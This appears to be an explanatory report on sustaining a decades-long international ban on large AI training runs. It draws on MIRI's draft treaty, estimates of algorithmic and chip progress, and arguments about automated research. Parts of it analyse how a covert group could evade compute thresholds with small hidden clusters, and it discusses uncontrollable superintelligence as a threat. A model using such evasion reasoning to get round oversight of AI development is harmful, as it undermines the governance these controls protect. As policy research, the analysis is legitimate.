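# Sustaining a decades-long halt on AI development as illicit training becomes cheap

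## What would a decades-long halt on AI forbid, and why would it have to last so long?

A halt on AI development is an internationally enforced ban on training AI systems above a stated limit. Its proponents mostly fear artificial superintelligence, a system much better than humans at every intellectual task, which its makers might be unable to control. Most would lift the ban once researchers know how to build such a system safely. A smaller group would keep it until the arrival of brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. In either case, the ban might have to last for decades. As computers get cheaper and methods improve over that time, smaller and smaller groups become able to build a forbidden system, and people disagree about whether any ban could survive that.

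### How to measure a training run

Training produces a modern AI model. A computer passes an enormous quantity of text, images or practice problems through a network of adjustable numbers, and after each batch it shifts those numbers slightly to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but a company with millions of users also needs a great many chips for inference. A halt in the usual sense stops people from making new models but lets them keep running the old ones.

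Most proposals limit the amount of computing used to train a model as a stand-in for its abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run is forbidden or needs approval.

These numbers are easier to grasp in terms of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take a thousand H100s four weeks, or a single one about 77 years.

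### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a halt, with commentary on each article. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The draft is a useful reference design because it includes specific numbers. The table lists its limits beside the conversion above.

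| Training run | Rule in the draft | H100-years needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | up to 0.8 | up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring | 0.8 to 77 | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | over 77 | over 5 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden | over 8 | over 6 months |

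The treaty's top limit on training compute is deliberately set below what frontier models already used when it was drafted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says about 30 had passed 10²⁵, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The treaty would therefore push new training back to less than a tenth of GPT-4's scale. It limits further training of existing models separately because many large models are already public. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

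The last column uses sixteen H100s because that is the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Larger clusters would have to move to declared, inspected sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Scher and colleagues assume faster training than the table does. With 50% utilisation and a lower-precision number format that doubles an H100's speed, they calculate that the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Both figures are correct on those assumptions. They think two years is long enough to make a forbidden run from scratch "somewhat impractical" on hidden hardware. But the limit for existing models is lower, and sixteen chips would cross it, at 10²³ FLOP, in only about ten weeks.

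Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves, because better methods get more out of the same computing. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body set up by the treaty would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but include them because they see no way to avoid them.

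Under the halt, people could keep using existing chatbots, and companies could keep their data centres, subject to inspection. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one, though the treaty's governing council could cap yearly output. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal, and the technical body could exempt self-driving cars or medical systems even from the top limit on training compute. A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and could use only methods on an approved list.

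The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto. MIRI lists possible responses to a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway: sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A member could leave after twelve months' notice.

### Why decades

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once the field has a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the work of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend) and experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence. They expect this to be hard but don't claim to know how hard. They write that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough. They also describe problems that would remain even if alignment proved easy, among them mass unemployment and the concentration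 of power in whoever controls the technology.

This argument from prudence gives a good reason to build a treaty that can last for decades, since governments can always end a long halt early, but it doesn't show that decades are needed. The main objection is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, in which case a short halt would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of that kind may be too weak to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy, and that one shouldn't stake so much on the plan. Someone who is more hopeful about automated research will want a much shorter halt, and can avoid most of the difficulties of a long one.

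Advocates of brain emulation cannot shorten the wait in this way, because they are waiting for a specific technology. To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve it, image it finely enough to trace the connections between its some 86 billion nerve cells, work out how each cell responds to its inputs, and run the resulting model as a program. Advocates favor emulation because the result should think and care about things much as the person did, whereas nobody chose the motives of a trained network line by line. They believe a world with emulated people would be better placed to handle superintelligence afterwards.

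Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation that it could arrive before the middle of the century if simulating the electrical behaviour of nerve cells is enough. Sandberg later assigned probabilities to the uncertain steps, and his middle estimate fell somewhat after 2050, with a wide spread. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviewed progress since the roadmap in recording brain activity, mapping wiring and building models. Complete wiring diagrams now exist for a roundworm and for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 nerve cells. Sceptics point out that biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, yet the field still doesn't accept any emulation of it as faithful. Planning for emulation therefore means planning for a halt of roughly 25 to 50 years, and a sceptic would put no upper limit on it.

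The MIRI draft treaty could hinder this purpose. Brain emulation depends on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which Scher and colleagues list among the fields the treaty might later restrict if work there seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Emulation would also need a great deal of computing power, and the draft forbids research into better AI chips.

### A limit that protects less each year

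Here, a "dangerous" training run is one large enough, with the methods of its day, to produce the kind of system the halt exists to prevent. Nobody knows how large that is. For illustration, this example assumes that it takes 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the top limit, on the day the treaty enters into force. Algorithmic progress then reduces that figure by a factor of about three a year, according to the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that pace held, a dangerous run would need only 10²⁴ FLOP after about two years, which would put it in the range that requires approval. After a little more than six years it would need 10²² FLOP, and a developer could carry it out on sixteen chips in under three weeks without telling anyone.

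Cheaper hardware also makes this worse. The draft treaty measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100 chip, so the permitted sixteen always represent the same amount of computing power. But as a cluster of that size gets cheaper and takes up less space, more people can own the largest cluster the treaty leaves unrestricted.

A treaty can respond to this in three ways. One is to start with a low limit as a buffer, which is how Scher and colleagues describe theirs. But if the computation needed falls by a factor of three a year, each tenfold reduction in the limit adds about two years. A thirty-year buffer would require a limit about fourteen powers of ten lower, which would ban computations that an H100 finishes in less than a thousandth of a second. The trend may not continue for thirty years, especially with the research banned, but the calculation shows that a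 buffer can do little on its own.

The draft treaty also allows its limits to be lowered over time. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the change lasts only if both Washington and Beijing agree. Each time the limits fall, inspectors have to look for smaller sites. Scher and colleagues concede that even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

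The remaining option is to stop the progress itself, which is why the research articles matter so much in a long halt. A low limit might be mostly sufficient for two or three years, but a thirty-year halt depends almost entirely on whether governments can keep methods from improving, in secret as well as in the open.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

No halt is in force. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill in the US Congress in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and suspend development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules,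 with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Courts could also dissolve companies that break the law, and the government would have to seek matching agreements with other countries, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

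The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) judged it unclear what the party would do about AI. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, but the new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto.

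Some company leaders want to slow AI development without stopping it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a law with outside safety tests and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still called a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His waiting period would restrict how a trained model is used, whereas the MIRI draft controls training and lets inference continue. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could assume that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once models can automate a substantial part of AI research, a halt would have to control inference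 as well, by more invasive means.

President Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported after he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI, though no written statement from the talks mentions this. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and Washington tightened its limits on China's access to chips in the same week. In the Chinese state news agency's account, carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of working together to ensure "that AI remains under human control",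 which falls far short of offering to limit training.

MIRI imagines the United States and China building up to a treaty in stages, with secure channels between officials in the second stage and negotiated limits on training in the third. In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and their negotiators discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents. The channel was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

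## How fast does a forbidden training run get cheaper?

A training run gets cheaper as algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP it needs and as better price-performance lets each dollar buy more FLOP. These effects multiply, so if new methods halve the FLOP a run needs and new chips halve the price per FLOP, the run costs a quarter as much. Estimates of chip price-performance agree fairly well, since chips have prices and data sheets. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute each year, a gap that greatly affects how long a compute threshold stays useful.

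### Better methods

A direct way to measure algorithmic progress would be to train models of several sizes with old and new methods and compare them. This would be very expensive at the scale of the best models, so researchers mostly infer progress from existing models. They need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret. Capability is also hard to track, because a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) often stops being informative within a year or two, once the best models get nearly everything right.

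Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as its size N and its training data D grow:

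error = A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow each year, so that a recent model has the same predicted error as an older one that was larger and trained on more text. With the growth rates that fit best, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year, or between 1.8 and 5.3 across the interval. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages (post-training) that teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

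The equation also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called that assumption clearly false, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

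A newer estimate includes some of the gains from post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from adding compute while the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe. On average k was 0.168, while among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods can stand in for compute in this equation, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k depends on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20, and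 with the statistical error included the range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, used a simpler method. He recorded when a model first reached a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, and how quickly later models matched that score with less compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level, and by a factor of nearly 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher.

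The rates at individual score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. The same commenter suspected that the result depended on two models known for using compute wastefully, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Scher's own forecast was 20 times a year, lower than his headline estimate, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. He had previously used 3. The difference matters for the draft treaty because a dangerous run would shrink from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP in about two years and four months at 20 times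 a year, compared with a little over six years in the earlier illustration.

### Copying a capability or creating one

Scher measured what he calls catch-up, the fall in the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given level of compute. Catch-up should be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and may learn how the leader got there. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3% of its training compute.

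This explains much of the gap between the estimates. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 figure because the compute recorded for such a model omits the compute used to train its teacher. Scher includes them because in practice followers will use whatever models exist. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried a method much like Scher's and got a median of about 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400. They considered this method less reliable than their main one, but Scher thinks it is better because it draws on more models.

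The catch-up rate applies to a violator who wants to rebuild a model from before the halt, because that violator can use all of these shortcuts. Someone who wants a capability that nobody has reached cannot use all of them, since distillation makes it cheaper to match the teacher but not to go beyond it, and there is no successful project to imitate. The halt exists to prevent a system that nobody has built yet, so the frontier rate is the better guide to the cost of the first dangerous run, and 60 times a year is probably much too pessimistic. After a breach, other groups would be copying an existing system, and their costs could fall much faster.

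How reassuring this is depends on which systems are dangerous. Barnett counts as dangerous any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one. If existing models meet that description, or nearly do, catch-up matters from the first day of the halt.

Some evidence suggests that methods contribute less at the frontier than these yearly rates imply. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), frontier models have improved mainly because companies used more compute. Training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the study period, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Better methods had their largest effects below the frontier. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a violator without a leading company's private methods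 might start far behind.

Some improvements may also work better in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds more widely, some of the measured progress came from companies applying a few good ideas at larger scales, and someone limited to small runs would gain less from those ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so conclusions about frontier models require extrapolating by another five powers of ten.

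Experts' best guesses also differ widely. Anson Ho's is about a factor of 10 a year for training as a whole, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and arrives at about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, though it is mainly about the cost of running models. A factor of 3 to 6 a year seems a reasonable working range for someone creating a new capability, and 10 to 20 for someone copying an old one, but confidence in both ranges should be low.

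### Cheaper chips

Hardware is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The result grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Growth has been similar over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so performance per dollar rose by about 50% a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same rate for computing in general over six decades.

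The gains come in jumps when a new generation of chips arrives. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Older chips became only slightly cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A violator who can get only old chips therefore misses most of the improvement. The estimate uses peak speeds from data sheets and prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is probably less than an outsider would have to pay.

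These figures end in 2025, so they don't include the effect of the 2026 chip and memory shortages on prices. A shortage that doubled the price of every chip would cancel about 1.7 years of progress for as long as it lasted.

New chips also need less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that the energy per operation halves about every two years. At the H100's best efficiency, the chips alone would use about 200 megawatt-hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After six more years of the same trend, new chips could do it with about 26. This helps a violator partly because a site that draws less power is easier to hide.

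### What a run costs after t years

Let a be the factor by which algorithms improve each year and h the factor for hardware. Then

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (a × h)^t

Suppose a dangerous run costs $1 billion in computing when the halt begins, with a = 3 and h = 1.4 (slightly below Epoch AI's central estimate for chips). The cost then falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, to $57 million after two years, $3.2 million after four, and $100,000 after about 6.4. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the decline on a log scale, so an error in a matters more than a similar error in h. The table keeps h at 1.4 and varies a.

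| Yearly factor for algorithms (a) | Where it comes from | Years from $1 billion to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Slow end of the 2024 interval, Ho and colleagues | 10.0 |
| 3 | Central estimate for 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues | 6.4 |
| 6 | Central estimate of 2025, Ho and colleagues | 4.3 |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 3.5 |
| 16 | Catch-up, median, Scher | 3.0 |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average, Scher | 2.1 |

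The $1 billion is an assumption, because nobody knows how large a dangerous run is. If the price falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, a run that starts out ten times as expensive reaches any given price only 1.6 years later, and a thousandfold error moves the date by less than five years. For a halt of several decades, the rate of decline therefore matters much more than the starting price.

The formula cannot hold for decades, though, because with the same numbers the $1 billion run would cost less than a tenth of a cent after twenty years.

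The formula also counts only the computing for the final run. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A violator would have to find, steal or make data of similar quality. Skilled staff don't get four times cheaper every year, and their salaries would probably be the larger expense by the time the computing costs $100,000. Developers also pay for failed experiments, since many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones. That cost is highest for a group seeking a new capability, because a copier can learn from others' mistakes. The full price of a breach would therefore fall more slowly than the formula implies, though a violator could save money by starting from a public model.

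All these rates come from an open and well-funded field, in which many researchers published their methods and companies bought more and better chips every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the best language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5 times a year. A halt would remove much of that money and openness, so the rates could be much lower.

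## Would algorithms keep improving during a halt?

During a halt, people could still think about better methods and try ideas on a few chips. How much algorithmic progress would slow depends on how much of it needed large machines, and researchers have only recently begun to measure that.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

The best evidence for a sharp slowdown comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of the comparison of transformers and LSTMs mentioned earlier. In it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a given prediction error and a new one needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). In earlier estimates f was a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the size of the training run.

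Researchers started with a small transformer of modern design and replaced its parts, one at a time, with older versions. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. The total stayed under 100 even after the researchers added estimates from other work for changes they couldn't test, such as better data. By comparison, the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

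To explain the gap, they trained three families of models at many sizes: modern transformers, transformers with parts from around 2017, and LSTMs. In each family the error fell towards a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the part above the floor followed a simple law:

error above the floor = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of the excess error in a modern transformer but only 14% in an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens as runs grow. The lines for the two transformers were almost parallel, so years of refinements reduced the compute needed by roughly the same small factor at every run size.

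Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and on a log scale 88% of that comes from the two changes whose savings depend on size. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of research would have cut compute by a factor of only about 20, which is less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

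If this is right, much of the measured progress would stop when training runs stopped growing. The remaining 2.6-fold improvement from 2017 to 2023 comes to about 17% a year.

The extrapolated total is sensitive to the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents, though. If that difference is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training. But the two size-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all these variations, which matters more for a halt than the exact total.

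Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the MIT results, with a larger total, to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It concludes that a firm limit on training would work better than people had thought, and that bans on research are less necessary. This is true of a short halt, but doubling every 13 months still reduces the compute needed a thousandfold in 11 years, which is too fast for a halt of several decades. Almost all of the gain that remains at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the transformer, so progress during a halt would depend heavily on whether someone finds another method as good.

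### Why small tests mislead

People limited to small runs would also have trouble telling which of their ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." For example, the scaling rule that OpenAI researchers fitted to small models in 2020, since replaced by Chinchilla scaling, led developers to use too little data. The error hardly mattered in runs like those the researchers had tested, but it grew with the size of the run.

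Small experiments on filtering training text can mislead in the same way. Careful filtering helps a small model, which has limited capacity, but a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Large training runs can also fail in ways that small ones don't, for instance when the updates to the network become so large that training collapses.

Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject methods that would work at larger scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so researchers who could train only small models might have abandoned one of the most valuable ideas of recent years. A covert group could risk using an untested method, but it wouldn't get a proper test of that method until its first large run.

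Even small experiments need compute, and the amount available for them has also been growing. In an informal run of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping growth two years later caused a delay of only about a year, because developers already had so much hardware by then. A halt with limits on training would go further by also restricting the use of existing chips.

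### What researchers did with a few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past inventions had needed and reached a less reassuring result. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train the models in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

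About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. Nine used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, although some needed many chips for a brief test. The draft treaty would leave clusters of sixteen H100s unmonitored, twice the eight in Barnett's example.

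Inventing the transformer took little compute. All the experiments in the original 2017 paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in just over a day. Experiments of that size could not have shown the full benefit, but Gundlach and colleagues found a several-fold advantage in even smaller runs, which would be hard to miss. A small group could therefore still find the next transformer, although the dependence on scale makes the discovery less certain and would keep the group from seeing the method's full benefit.

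Barnett's figures probably understate the computing that research used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and often leave large-scale tests to later work. He also had no access to the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them sparingly, run them for longer, and look for methods that suit small machines. The sample also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

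Some evidence suggests that ideas needing little compute to develop are running out. The compute used to develop each innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, faster than chips got cheaper. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, which is the draft treaty's highest limit for training one model. But companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use less compute, so the trend may reflect habit as much as need. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would also need legal limits.

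*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that progress could outlast growth in compute. It reports that DeepSeek trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips. This is good evidence that clever methods can replace a lot of hardware, but little evidence about what tiny clusters can do, since 2.8 million hours is still more than 300 years on a single chip.

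### Better data

Better training data may matter more than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large share of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he admits he relies on experience rather than detailed evidence.

Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12 over the oldest, and the newest recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7. With both combined, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. This rate is probably the most useful single number for a halt, because it describes progress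 in small training runs of a fixed size.

The estimate may still be too low, because Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data (text written by other models) or post-training, and some recipes would do better in larger runs. But it could be too high for a halt, because it comes from years when thousands of people worked openly on the problem. Most of the data gains also came from better selection of the same web pages, which cannot go on forever.

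Data work would be hard to stop by limiting training. Cleaning a collection of text doesn't require a forbidden training run, and neither does running existing models to write new examples. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A group still has to train something to find out whether its new data helps, but it can learn part of this from small models.

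### AI systems as researchers

A halt that began now would also leave existing models in place. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so one that could automate AI research might drive fast progress through inference alone. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so such a model would just fit on a cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

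AI models are quickly becoming able to do more research without people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes companies that are working to automate their own engineers and researchers but still depend on humans. He expects that dependence to fall a great deal within several years. He thinks AI systems would probably do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. That would weaken any plan based on watching a few thousand experts, because a violator can copy an AI system that does research at almost no cost.

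Whether a large supply of such labour would speed up progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists of AI often describe this with a number r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own methods make each round of progress faster than the last, while below 1 each round is slower. Published estimates disagree on whether r is above or below 1.

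Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks many of those estimates contain two errors. They are based on efficiency improving only 3-fold a year, when he believes the rate was nearer 10-fold, and this makes r too low. They also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers, which makes r too high. He leans towards thinking that a lack of compute would hold automated researchers back, but he puts about a 15% chance on a 100,000-fold gain in one year, which would defeat almost any compute threshold.

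Those who expect faster progress can reasonably reply that AI researchers could pick experiments more carefully, and that much of the work on data is easy to automate because it consists of trying variations and measuring the result. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of training data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Scher notes that no public evidence settles how far compute limits frontier research.

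Most of this debate concerns companies with huge data centres, but a halt would make compute much scarcer. On a hidden cluster of sixteen chips, every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments. A small group would gain patient, skilled labour but could test few ideas. The greater danger is a government with a secret data centre, or a company that does forbidden research with the compute it is permitted to use for inference. Either could run thousands of AI researchers and still have chips left for experiments.

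### A cheap algorithm from the brain

So far, this section has assumed that a dangerous system would descend from today's language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects it to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, that might need very little compute.

Byrnes believes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across its surface, that starts out random and learns from experience. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, without further modification, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that the core algorithm must be fairly simple and that someone could find it. He guesses that training a system of human ability from scratch would take roughly one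 gaming graphics card.

A card of that kind, running for a year, would stay below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's oversight begins. The treaty would be unsafe even if Byrnes were wrong by a lot. A rough estimate of the computing a brain does in a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and sixteen H100s could do it in about a year and a half. Byrnes also expects the breakthrough to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, so inspectors would have no large project to look for.

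Critics doubt that such a powerful method could have escaped notice for so long. Byrnes concedes that this is rare but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as valuable ideas that people missed for years. Other critics point out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without finding a core algorithm. Several newer language model designs have matched the transformer but not clearly beaten it, which suggests that they all face the same limit and that most gains come from size. Byrnes's defenders answer that the limit may come from the approach these designs share.

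Another objection is that the cortex may work much like a transformer, in which case the important differences lie elsewhere in the brain or in details that a simple account leaves out. Weaker versions would probably come before a complete one, and they might give governments some warning.

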